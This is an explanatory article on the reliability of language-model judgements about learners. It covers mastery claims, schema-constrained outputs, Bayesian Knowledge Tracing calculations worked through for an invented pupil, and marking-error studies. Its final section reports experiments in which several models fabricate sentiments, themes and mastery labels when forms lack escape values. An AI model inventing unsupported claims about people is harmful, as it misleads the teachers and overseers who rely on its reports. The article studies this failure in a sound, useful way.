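# Reliability of language-model judgements about learners: fixed answer formats, unsupported claims of mastery and the risks of automated student assessment

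## What language models are asked to judge about learners

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies on the risks of these models in education, describes their core task as predicting the most probable next token from the ones before it. The models learn to do this from very large collections of textbooks, essays, forums and websites.

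Schools, universities and software companies now use language models to mark answers, estimate which skills a learner has acquired, and write comments and reports, which teachers used to do themselves. Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, already has millions of users, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language-model tutors. The judgements these systems produce look similar on screen but differ considerably in how far they go beyond what the learner's work shows.

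### A mark, a mastery claim and a general statement

Maya, an invented learner aged 10, answers four questions on adding fractions in an online exercise. She gets 1/2 + 1/4, 1/3 + 1/6 and 2/5 + 3/10 right. For 1/3 + 1/4 she writes 2/7, but the correct answer is 7/12. The software has only these four answers, without her working, her timings or any record of earlier lessons.

Marking a single answer is the narrowest judgement a language model is asked to make about a learner. If the learner answers 2/7 and the correct answer is 7/12, comparing the two is enough to mark it wrong. An essay leaves more room for disagreement, because the marker has to interpret a rubric (a list of criteria and the points each earns), but the evidence is still the text itself.

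A mastery claim is a statement that a learner has or has not mastered a skill. Mastery means knowing the skill well enough to use it reliably, which nobody can observe directly. For example, "Maya can add fractions" is a claim about how she will do in future on sums she has never seen. The National Research Council's *Knowing What Students Know* (2001) says that assessments "do not offer a direct pipeline into a student's mind". An assessment result is an estimate from a small sample of what a person knows and can do. It can also shift for reasons unrelated to achievement, such as the choice of content, the question format or the learner's health that day.

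General statements about a learner describe strengths, motivation or needs rather than knowledge of a topic such as fractions: "Maya is a confident mathematician who should check her work more carefully." Adak and colleagues distinguish mastery from misconceptions, goals, confusion, frustration and engagement, and point out that an estimate of mastery contains no information about the others. They add that these other states may be more useful to a tutor but are harder to infer and to keep stable.

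*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to measurement theorist Michael Kane's framework, lists four inferences that connect a piece of work to a conclusion about a person. Scoring turns an observation into a score. Generalisation treats the score as a reflection of performance across the test setting, and extrapolation treats it as a reflection of performance in the real world. The last inference, implications, applies the score to a decision. Marking Maya's 2/7 as wrong requires only scoring. A claim of mastery also requires generalisation, and usually some extrapolation, since her teacher cares about fractions outside the exercise too. A remark about her confidence requires extrapolating much further, from four sums to a trait.

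Each inference needs its own evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the same framework, lists the wording of questions and the training of markers under scoring, and the sampling of questions and the sample size under generalisation. Even if a model marked every fraction sum correctly, that would therefore not show whether four sums are a large enough sample.

The same point appears in evidence-centred design, a method of test construction that treats an assessment as an argument. *Generative AI as a Design Variable* (2026) describes the method as a chain from task design to the learner's observed performance to a claim about learning. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the parts of such an argument using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's terms. A warrant is the rule that lets someone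 move from the data to the claim, backing supports the warrant, and a rebuttal names other explanations for the data.

The data for "Maya can add fractions" are four answers, and the warrant is something like "children who have the skill get most such sums right". The warrant is reasonable, but the claim is open to an obvious rebuttal, because in the three sums she got right, one denominator is a multiple of the other, which makes them easier. "Maya is confident" has no accepted warrant linking four typed fractions to a child's confidence. More sums of the same kind would not support that claim, though they would strengthen the claim that she can add fractions.

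### From answers to a label on a screen

In most systems of this kind, software collects learners' answers, places them in a prompt, receives a completed form from the model and shows the contents to a teacher. Each stage can introduce its own kinds of error.

**Collecting the answers.** The number and choice of questions limit what anyone can later conclude, as does the list of skills under which the software files each answer. Adak and colleagues warn that a wrong or overly coarse list gives mastery estimates that are internally consistent but educationally wrong. If the software has a single skill for "adding fractions", Maya's record is three out of four. If it files sums like 1/3 + 1/4 separately, she has three out of three on one skill and none out of one on the other.

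The distinction between types of sum matters. In *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, fourth-graders answered 37% of additions and subtractions correctly when the denominators were the same and 1% when they differed, though their curriculum had not yet covered sums with different denominators. Some systems then apply knowledge tracing to the record, estimating a learner's mastery or next answer from the sequence of past answers. Any flaws in the skill list carry over into these estimates.

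The prompt is the text the model receives as input. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) studied a marking system using 3,041 answers from computer science students at a Spanish university. The system's prompt contained the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer. The system in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) adds a rubric and an instruction to select exactly one rubric item in each category. The points for those items add up to the grade.

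The model cannot use details about a learner that the designer leaves out of the prompt. If Maya's prompt contains only "right, right, right, wrong", it omits the telling detail that she wrote 2/7. Rephrasing a question or reordering the examples can also change the output, according to evidence cited by Xiong and colleagues, who conclude that the prompt can itself be a source of measurement error.

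The model's reply usually has to fit a schema, a machine-readable form that sets which fields the model must fill and what kind of value each one takes. The form is most often in the JSON data format. The model may not leave out a required field. In the system that Zhao and colleagues studied, the schema has fields for four dimensions of quality, a total score and a written comment.

A German marking prompt printed in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) is stricter still. It requires a single JSON object with exactly one entry for each criterion in the rubric and no others, and each entry must contain a value. The model may also give a short quotation or paraphrase from the student's answer as evidence, but it may leave that text empty if there is no direct evidence. Leaving it empty is sometimes proper, because there is nothing to quote when the student never made the argument.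 But a reader cannot tell from the form alone whether a value without evidence reflects a missing argument or a guess by the model.

Constrained decoding makes a model's reply follow a schema, which a prompt alone cannot guarantee. At each step of generation, it blocks every token that would break the schema. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* says that the model will not omit a required key or give a value outside a closed list of options. Developers must mark every field as required, but they can allow a field to be "null", meaning it has no value. They can also set a minimum length for a list.

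That promise covers only the shape of the reply, so the content can still be false. According to the guide, the model will always try to fit the schema, which can lead to hallucinations (invented content) when the input is unrelated to it. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. An entry such as "null" or "insufficient evidence" is an escape value, a permitted way for the model to decline to judge. Escape values matter most in closed lists, because a choice between "mastered" and "not mastered" leaves no room for a caveat. A free-text field does leave room, as Usman (2026) observes in *PhantomFill*, an experimental study of forms that cannot be filled honestly.

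The order of the fields matters because OpenAI's models fill them in the order the schema lists them, and a language model predicts each token from those already written. If the mastery level comes before the reasons, the model writes the reasons after it has already given the level. The reasons may then look like the basis for the level without having influenced it.

Finally, the software presents the entries as a coloured label or a paragraph, which tends to lose information. The label "Developing", for example, looks the same whether it is based on four answers or four hundred. A detailed layout can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between the scores for different dimensions of the same answers, so what looked like several separate findings was largely one overall impression. They warn that the structured format may create unwarranted confidence in the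 detail.

Designers can make some of the uncertainty explicit. *RAG-KT* (2026), a system that turns answer histories into written reports, includes the number of attempts in its prompt to indicate how far to trust the history. Its reports give a predicted probability and a risk analysis alongside the summary of mastery.

### Kinds of error

In an ordinary marking error, the marker misreads the available evidence. If the model marks Maya's 2/7 as correct, anyone with the answer sheet can see the mistake and fix it.

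An unsupported claim is a statement about a learner that the data given to the model do not justify, even if it is true. For example, the claim in a report that Maya loves mathematics is unsupported if it is based only on four sums. She may well love mathematics, but her answers can neither confirm nor refute it. Unsupported claims are therefore harder to catch than marking errors, particularly when they are plausible and kind.

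Fabrication is the extreme case, in which a model gives a concrete value or statement when the input contains no evidence for any. Recording a skill as "mastered" after three right answers out of four goes further than the data allow, but it has some basis, whereas a description of how Maya behaved in class would have none. Usman's experiments avoid arguments about scoring by using inputs that deliberately lack the relevant information. For example, when nobody has transcribed a customer's call, any definite entry about what the customer felt counts as fabricated.

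When there is too little evidence about a learner, a model should decline to give a judgement, which is called abstention. When it does judge, its confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the judgements are right. For example, of a hundred mastery claims made with 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct.

Two older terms, reliability and validity, apply to any test. Reliability is the extent to which a result would repeat. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define it as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure, and stress that there is no single correct definition of a replication. The investigator has to decide what may vary, such as the questions, the occasion or the marker. This choice is easy to get wrong for language models. Suppose a developer sends Maya's four answers to the model ten times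 and gets "developing" every time. This shows that the result is consistent over runs of the model, but not whether Maya would get "developing" on four other sums, or on the same sums on another day.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support how people interpret and use a result. It is a property of the interpretation, not of the test, so the same answers can be good grounds for setting Maya another sum like 1/3 + 1/4 and very poor grounds for moving her to a lower group. High reliability does not make an interpretation valid. Lee and Harris note that bias, a consistent error in one direction, can reduce validity without affecting reliability. For example, a model that treated every skipped question as proof of ignorance would be perfectly consistent, but its judgements would not be valid.

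### What Maya's answers could support

Suppose the exercise ends with a form for Maya's teacher. The form has three required fields: her mastery level, chosen from "mastered", "developing" and "not mastered"; a list of two misconceptions; and a written remark on her attitude. None of the fields allows an answer such as "not enough evidence".

| Field | A likely entry | What the four answers support |
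|---|---|---|
| Mastery level | "Developing" | Three of four sums correct; too few for a firm level |
| First misconception | "Adds numerators and denominators separately" | She appears to have done this once |
| Second misconception | "Does not understand equivalent fractions" | Nothing |
| Attitude | "Maya is motivated and keeps trying" | Nothing |

Rating Maya's mastery level as "developing" is also a claim, although it looks cautious, because it rules out mastery on the basis of one wrong answer. How much four answers can show has to be calculated from how often children guess correctly or slip on sums they can do.

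There is evidence for the first misconception, that fractions are added by adding the numerators and the denominators as if they were whole numbers. *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions* reports this as the most common error and gives 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7 as its example. On sums with different denominators, 62% of fourth-graders made the mistake, and 22% still did in Grade 6. A teacher who saw Maya's answer would suspect the same misconception. But she answered three other sums with different denominators correctly, which is evidence against a settled misconception. Children also often switch between sound and faulty procedures on nearly identical fraction problems, so one instance does not establish a habit. The evidence supports saying that Maya seems to have added the numerators and the denominators on one question, but not that she believes fractions add this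 way.

The model listed a second misconception only because the format requires at least two. Maya made one error, and her correct answers are evidence against the second misconception in the table, since a child who adds 2/5 and 3/10 correctly has probably rewritten 2/5 as 4/10. If the second entry had been optional, the model could have listed only the first.

The closest thing to evidence for the remark on attitude is that Maya answered all four questions, but a child who was bored, anxious or in a hurry might have done the same. The field accepts free text, so the model could write a compliment or state that the answers give no information about attitude.

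## How many answers a claim of mastery needs

Maya got three fraction sums right and one wrong, and was labelled "developing" on the form. How much four answers can support depends on how often children who lack the skill get such a sum right anyway, and how often children who have it get one wrong. Given estimates of these two rates, we can use probability theory to calculate how far each answer should shift the judgement.

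### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

The best-known method for this calculation is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992) describes an early version, which Corbett and Anderson built into a program that taught students to write short pieces of code. For each programming rule in the course, the tutor kept a running estimate of the probability that the student had learned it. It set exercises until every estimate reached 0.95. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers still widely use that threshold, though some have used 0.8 or 0.9.

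The method treats a skill as something a learner either has or lacks, with nothing in between. It needs four numbers, which Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, define as follows:

- The prior, L, is the probability that the learner has the skill before the first question.
- The guess rate, G, is the probability that a learner who lacks the skill answers correctly.
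- The slip rate, S, is the probability that a learner who has the skill answers wrongly.
- The learning rate, T, is the probability that a learner who lacks the skill acquires it at each opportunity to practise.

After a right answer, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the learner has the skill:

L(after right) = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)

The numerator is the probability that a learner has the skill and answers correctly. The denominator adds the probability that a learner lacks it and guesses correctly. After a wrong answer the formula is:

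L(after wrong) = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G))

A last step allows for learning, by moving some of the remaining probability across:

L(next) = L(after) + (1 − L(after))T

As an illustration, suppose Maya has a prior of 0.4, a guess rate of 0.25 and a slip rate of 0.1. The learning rate is set to zero because the aim is to find out what she already knew. A guess rate of 0.25 fits a question with four options. For typed fractions, the guess rate covers every way of reaching the right answer without the skill, including a method that happens to work on easy sums.

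For her first answer, the probability that she has the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that she lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Once she has answered correctly, the probability that she has the skill rises to 0.36 / 0.51, or 0.71, which is the starting point for the next answer. The table shows this probability after each of her four answers, under these assumptions and two less favourable sets.

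| | Guess rate 0.25 | Guess rate 0.5 (true or false) | Guess rate 0.25, imperfect marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After one right | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| After two right | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| After three right | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| After the fourth, wrong | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

In the first column, a tutor with a threshold of 0.95 would have recorded mastery after the third sum and moved on. Maya would never have seen 1/3 + 1/4, the only sum that gave her trouble. Simpler rules have the same weakness. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes older problem sets on ASSISTments, an American platform for practising mathematics, where students advanced once they had answered three questions correctly in a row.

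If the questions had been true or false, three right answers would have given only 0.80, because someone who knows nothing would get about half of them right by guessing. It would take six right answers in a row to pass 0.95. A report of "three out of three" therefore needs to include the question format.

With so few answers, the prior also has a large influence. At a guess rate of 0.25, Maya's full record gives 0.61 if the prior is 0.2 and 0.90 if it is 0.6. If a system gives every learner the same prior, its first estimates mostly describe the group. In ASSISTments records from 2019 to 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that the method predicted students' first answers on a skill no better than chance, but its predictions improved with more answers.

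The skill list can matter more than either rate. If all four sums are filed under one skill, Maya's probability of mastery ends at 0.81. If 1/3 + 1/4 is filed separately, her probability is 0.97 on the easier skill and 0.08 on the harder one. Both calculations apply the formula correctly to the same answers, but the single skill leads to a vague "developing", whereas the teacher can use the separate results to decide what to look at next.

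Corbett and colleagues estimated their parameters in advance from the records of a representative group of students. A prompt that contains only Maya's answers does not include these parameters. If a language model responds with a 90% probability that she has mastered the skill, its prior, guess rate and slip rate must have come from somewhere else, or it used none.

### Errors in marking

The calculation so far assumes that every mark is correct. Suppose the marker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A learner who has the skill then gets a mark of "correct" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865, and a learner who lacks it gets one with probability 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3125. The last column of the table uses these values in the formula in place of 0.9 and 0.25. Three answers marked correct now give 0.93, which is below the usual threshold, so a system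 that allowed for marking errors would set a fourth question.

The whole fall from 0.97 to 0.93 comes from accepting wrong answers. Rejecting 5% of right answers does not weaken the evidence from an answer marked correct, because it reduces the number of such marks in the same proportion for learners with and without the skill. But it makes an answer marked wrong weaker evidence that the learner lacks the skill, so a system that does not account for these rejections will underestimate learners who know the material.

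Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment*, examined how such marking errors affect estimates of mastery. They used about 53,000 answers from Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor with many users in West Africa. Students type their answers on a phone and often write correct answers in an unexpected form. For example, when asked for the missing number in 1/5 × 2/3 = _/15, one student wrote "2/15" instead of "2".

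Henkel and colleagues tested several marking methods on 4,463 hard-to-mark answers and compared the results with human marks. Simple string matching, which accepts only the expected text, was right 79% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model current in 2024, was right 97% of the time when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The researchers then marked the whole dataset by each method and fed the marks into Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, with a prior of 0.4, guess and slip rates of 0.299, a learning rate of 0.05 and a mastery threshold of 0.9. The mastery classification was wrong for 165 of 2,388 students (6.9%) with string matching and for 61 (2.6%) with GPT-4o.

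A mastery estimate can depend on very few answers. In one row of the results, for a lesson on writing decimals as fractions, a student's estimate was 0.128 with string matching and 0.913 with human marks. The update formula gives exactly these values when three answers are all marked wrong or all marked right, respectively. The difference therefore came from three answers in an unexpected format.

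That example also shows why the imperfect-marker column is optimistic. It treats marking errors as independent, but Henkel and colleagues observed that errors clustered around certain students and lessons. A student who writes every fraction in an unexpected form can lose every mark. One student had mastered no lessons according to string matching, but every lesson they completed according to human marks.

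Much of the fall from 6.9% to 2.6% may not have required a language model. The abstract attributes the higher figure to the rules-based marker that Rori was using, but the methods section describes a comparison with string matching, which is much cruder. Another rule-based method, which tidied the text and checked whether expressions were equivalent, was right on 96% of the hard answers. Several of the researchers work for or with Rori's owner, Rising Academies.

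In this study, a mastery estimate is "wrong" if it differs from the estimate based on human marks. The experiment measures how marking errors affect mastery estimates, and it shows that a few errors can reverse a verdict. It cannot show that the estimates based on perfect marks were true, because nobody tested separately whether the students had mastered the lessons.

### The same limit without a learning model

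Bayesian Knowledge Tracing reaches a 0.97 probability of mastery after three right answers partly because it allows for only two kinds of learner. In Maya's example, one kind gets 90% of sums right and the other gets 25%. The model cannot represent a child who gets 60% right because she can do some kinds of sum and not others.

A simpler calculation drops this assumption. Suppose Maya has some true success rate on sums of this kind, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, and that before she starts every value is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If she then gets n sums right out of n, the probability that her true rate is above 80% is:

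P(rate above 80%) = 1 − 0.8^(n + 1)

After three right answers out of three, the probability that she would get more than four in five right in the long run is 1 − 0.8^4, or 0.59, which is only somewhat more likely than not. Including her fourth answer lowers it to 0.26. Reaching 0.95 would take 13 right answers out of 13.

The figures of 0.97 and 0.59 are consistent because they measure different things. The 0.97 is the probability that Maya belongs to the better of two groups whose success rates are fixed in advance, while the 0.59 is the probability that her own success rate exceeds 80%. "Mastered" on a screen could mean either. *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* notes that many other learner models combine the degree of knowledge and the uncertainty of the estimate in a single number, and it proposes a model that keeps them apart. The uniform-prior calculation already separates them: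 80% is the level of skill, and 0.59 is how sure one can be that Maya has reached it.

Béguin and Straat (2019), in *On the Number of Items in Testing Mastery of Learning Objectives*, compared several definitions of a learner who has not mastered a skill. They defined mastery as a better than 80% chance of success on every question. Their measure was the Bayes factor, which states how many times better one hypothesis predicts the answers than another, and they required a factor of at least 20 before accepting mastery. For three right out of four, Maya's score, the results were:

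| Assumed success rate without mastery | Bayes factor for mastery |
|---|---|
| Not above 80% on every question | 1.2 |
| Below 60% on every question | 4.0 |
| Below 40% on every question | 11.7 |
| Below 20% on every question | 81.6 |

Her score is therefore almost no help in telling whether she has mastered fractions or is nearly there, which is usually what a teacher deciding whether to move on wants to know. It is strong evidence only against the possibility that she can hardly do fractions at all.

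As a general rule, Béguin and Straat suggest asking at least six questions, with five answered correctly, before claiming mastery, provided that the test is carefully designed for the purpose. Under their strictest comparison, a learner who makes one mistake needs eight right answers out of nine. They set a high standard because a student wrongly judged to have mastered a skill can miss out on extra teaching, whereas failing to recognise mastery does relatively little harm.

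They also examined 25 seven-question tests from an online mathematics platform. On these tests, which questions a learner got right could matter more than the total. One pattern with five right answers suggested non-mastery, because nearly all masters answered the two missed questions correctly. Another pattern, with only three right, suggested mastery because almost no non-masters could answer those three questions. A score reported only as "three out of four" does not show which questions the learner got right.

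### Reliability and the length of a test

Classical test theory approaches the problem through reliability. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer. If one question has reliability r, a test of k such questions has reliability:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Adding questions makes a score more reliable because lasting differences between learners add up, while luck on individual questions partly cancels out. If a single fraction sum had a reliability of 0.2, four sums would have a reliability of 0.50, meaning that half of the variation in scores between children would reflect lasting differences and half chance. Five sums would have a reliability of 0.56 and twenty would have 0.83. Reaching 0.90 would take 36 sums.

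The formula assumes that each added question measures the same thing equally well and that errors on different questions are independent. Twenty near-identical sums in one sitting do not meet the second condition, because misreading the instructions or having a headache may affect a child's answers to all of them. Reliability describes how well a test separates the members of a group. It does not give the probability that one child has mastered a skill, and it can be low in a class where every child has mastered the skill.

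Longer tests take time away from lessons. Corbett and colleagues capped the number of problems in each section of their school mathematics tutors because classes had a fixed number of hours with the software. At their research site in a Pittsburgh high school, an average of 18% of students mastered every skill in a section before reaching the cap, and the others moved on anyway. A system can handle this honestly by recording that a learner moved on without evidence of mastery.

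### What more questions of the same kind cannot show

These calculations describe only success on questions like those already asked. Even a hundred right answers to sums like 1/2 + 1/4 would not show whether Maya can add 1/3 and 1/4, whether she will still be able to add fractions next month, or why she wrote 2/7.

Corbett and colleagues found evidence of the first problem, transfer, in their programming tutor. Twenty-five students practised until the tutor's estimate reached 0.95 for every rule, then took three tests with exercises like those in the tutor. The model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86%, but the students scored 88%, 81% and 81%. The predictions were close, but too high on all three tests. Follow-up studies found no sign that forgetting or lack of effort was responsible for the gap. The students who fell short of their predictions had spent longer on the test.

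The researchers concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, a student could choose a programming command because the on-screen skill meter had not yet ticked it off. The less factual knowledge a student had, the more the model overestimated the test score. In another experiment, only one of two groups received extra feedback about the underlying concepts. Both groups needed about 39 problems to reach "mastery", but the group with extra feedback then scored 96% on the test and the other 86%, a difference that the mastery estimate did not reflect.

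Correct answers to repeated questions can also come from copying. An algebra tutor from the same laboratory asked students to calculate the height of a moving object at two times within one problem. When Corbett and colleagues analysed the questions separately, the estimated learning rate was 0.22 for the first and 0.94 for the second, where students could repeat what they had just done. Treating both as evidence of one skill gave 0.44, double the rate for the first question, which required students to recall the method.

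Corbett and Anderson had seen a related problem in 1992. Students who needed more exercises to reach an estimate of 0.95 did worse on a later quiz, with a correlation of −0.44. The number of exercises should not have predicted the quiz score if an estimate of 0.95 meant the same for every student. Different study habits or the unfamiliar quiz software may explain part of the correlation. Corbett and Anderson also suspected that the tutor was too generous to weaker students because it used the same parameters for everyone.

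Showing that a learner has retained a skill requires evidence from a later date. Standard Bayesian Knowledge Tracing leaves out forgetting and assumes that a learner who has acquired a skill never loses it. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues studied what happens after mastery in ALEKS, a commercial learning system whose owner employs them. Students can meet its stricter criterion with three right answers in a row and its looser one with two. In earlier data, students answered about 80% of questions correctly soon after mastering a topic. The rate later fell to just under 70% for topics under the looser criterion and about 55% for those under the stricter one.

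The stricter criterion looks worse here only because ALEKS normally applies it to harder topics. When the researchers assigned the criteria at random, students who had met the stricter one were less likely to forget. That advantage shrank over time, so students who did a little more practice on the day they learned a topic still needed a later check.

The cause of an error is even harder to infer from marks. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) reports interviews with a 12-year-old American boy who had passed more units of an individualised mathematics programme than most of his classmates. Its tests required scores of at least 80%. When Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, he added the 2 and the 10, decided where to put the point, and wrote 1.2. By the same method, he turned both 5/10 and 4/11 into 1.5, and saw nothing wrong with that.

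Benny answered decimal questions by counting the decimal places in the numbers and giving the answer the same total. This works for multiplication, and he correctly gave 8 × 0.4 as 3.2. Any number of multiplication questions would therefore have suggested that he had mastered decimals. He used the same rule for addition and gave 0.3 + 0.4 as 0.07. One addition question was enough to show that something was wrong, but it took a conversation to find out what he was thinking.

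For Maya, another sum such as 2/3 + 1/5 would be more useful than ten like 1/2 + 1/4. An answer of 3/8 would suggest that she again added the numerators and the denominators. The correct answer, 13/15, would make it more plausible that her earlier mistake was a slip. Asking her how she got 2/7 might reveal the cause faster than setting either kind of sum.

### Teachers also judge from little

A teacher may decide from one page of homework that a child understands fractions. It can seem unfair to require 13 right answers before software makes the same judgement, when nobody requires them of teachers.

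Part of the reply is that the teacher usually has other evidence besides the page. A teacher who has watched Maya add fractions for several weeks might reasonably start from a prior of 0.8 instead of 0.4. With the same guess and slip rates, her four answers then give a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.81. Under the same formula, the teacher can therefore be more confident than the software, provided the earlier observations were sound.

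Teachers can also choose the next question after seeing the last answer. Suppose Maya works through a new sum aloud and explains each step correctly. If children with the skill can do this 90% of the time and children without it 5% of the time, her explanation multiplies the odds of mastery by 18. A right answer to a typed sum, with a guess rate of 0.25, multiplies them by 3.6, and two such answers by about 13, so one good follow-up can be stronger evidence than two more typed sums.

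But context can also mislead. Benny's teacher regarded him as one of her best pupils in mathematics. An aide marked his work against an answer key and returned it to him, so the teacher would learn of his difficulties only if he raised them. Her favourable view agreed with his record of passed tests but was not independent evidence. Marking against the key could also understate what he knew. Benny complained that he lost marks for writing 2/4 where the key gave 1/2.

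In the 1973 case, the teacher and Erlwanger both knew the boy, but only Erlwanger asked him how he got his answers. That questioning, rather than being human, made the difference, though one case cannot show how often teachers misjudge their pupils. Software can also set another sum or ask for an explanation, if its designers let it do so before it has to fill in the form. A teacher who had only Maya's four answers and could not speak to her would have no better grounds than the software for judging her mastery.

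## Experiments on answer formats: invented entries and lost accuracy

The form for Maya's teacher had three required fields, and none of them allowed the answer "not enough evidence". Researchers have tested how language models fill in forms like this, though mostly with material from outside schools. They found that a fixed format can lead a model to invent an entry when it should decline to judge, and can also make it worse at questions it could otherwise answer. Letting the model reason before it fills in the form often restores the lost accuracy, but preventing invented entries usually requires changing the form.

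### What constrained decoding does to the probabilities

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula for how constrained decoding blocks tokens at each step:

P_C(token) = P(token) × 1[token is allowed] / Z

P(token) is the model's ordinary probability for the next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The term in square brackets is 1 if the schema allows the token and 0 if it does not. Z is the sum of P(token) over the allowed tokens, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1.

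Suppose each label is a single token, and a model filling in Maya's mastery level would give "insufficient evidence" a probability of 0.70, "developing" 0.20, "mastered" 0.08 and "not mastered" 0.02. If the schema allows only the last three labels, their total probability, Z, is 0.30, and dividing by Z raises their probabilities to 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. The teacher would most likely see "developing", and would not see that the model had given "insufficient evidence" a probability of 0.70.

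Nguyen and colleagues prove that this kind of blocking cannot lower the chance of a correct final answer under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the schema must allow the correct answer. If the correct answer Y is T tokens long, its probability after blocking is:

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability. But if the schema excludes the correct answer, that answer has zero probability, however well the model has reasoned. When four answers are too few to determine Maya's level, the correct entry is "insufficient evidence", which her form doesn't allow.

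Many systems describe the schema in the prompt but do not enforce it during decoding. A model can then still depart from the schema, for example by replying in prose that it cannot fill in a field. Most of the experiments below used this weaker constraint.

### Unanswerable questions in three formats

Usman built the PhantomFill tests around questions that nobody could answer from the input. In the main experiment, thirteen models had to report how people had reacted to 40 invented social media posts. The input included the number of likes and replies for each post, but not the text of any reply. Nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four were larger commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

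The input and the question stayed the same while the answer format changed. In one condition, the model answered in two to four sentences of prose. In another, it filled in a JSON form where every field allowed an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or null. In the last, it filled in a JSON form with required fields and no escape values. These fields included an overall sentiment chosen from a closed list, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative reaction.

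Any definite statement about what people thought counted as fabrication, so a simple program could score the forms. A language model scored the prose answers, and a second model from a different family agreed with it 93% of the time. The table shows the percentage of trials with fabrication, with models ordered from least to most fabrication in prose. Each model had 40 trials per format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 for each of the two forms.

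| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
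| Qwen3.5 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the clearest evidence that a format can cause fabrication. In prose, the model almost always wrote that there was no information about the replies. It never invented an answer when the format included escape values, but did so in all 40 trials without them, for example by calling opinion "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not been given. Usman ran GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, so being able to reason first did not prevent the fabrication.

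Ten of the thirteen models fabricated in every answer on the form without escape values. But most of them had little room to get worse, because eleven of the thirteen already fabricated in more than half of their prose answers. The average rate across all the models rose from 75% in prose to 85% on that form. Usman's general claim that the form itself causes hallucination therefore fits GPT-5.5 much better than the small open-weight models, which mostly invented reactions in any format.

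The low figures for two of the Claude models come mainly from refusals. Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form that had no escape values in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53. Sonnet 4.6, which is between them in size, usually filled it in. Usman concludes that resistance to such forms depends on training, not size. That is plausible, but three models whose training is not public cannot establish it.

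A refusal contains no invented entries, but software that expects a JSON form will treat it as a crash. If a developer's program resends the request until it gets a valid form, it will discard the refusals and keep the invented entries. Across the experiment, only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced no fabrications and no broken forms.

### Which fields the models invent

Usman repeated the test with 20 customer support tickets. The tickets listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but stated that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in every trial when the answer format had no escape values, and in none when it had them or when the model answered in prose.

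GPT-5.5 chose a definite customer sentiment from the closed list in all 20 trials, for example "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It invented entries in the list of complaints in 3 of 20 trials. It never invented the required quotation, but that field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quotation was available.

None of the Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused the form without escape values in all 20 trials. Opus returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could read without crashing. Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials, so a model's behaviour on one kind of form poorly predicts its behaviour on another. The ticket form asked for a customer's exact words, which may have made the lack of evidence more obvious.

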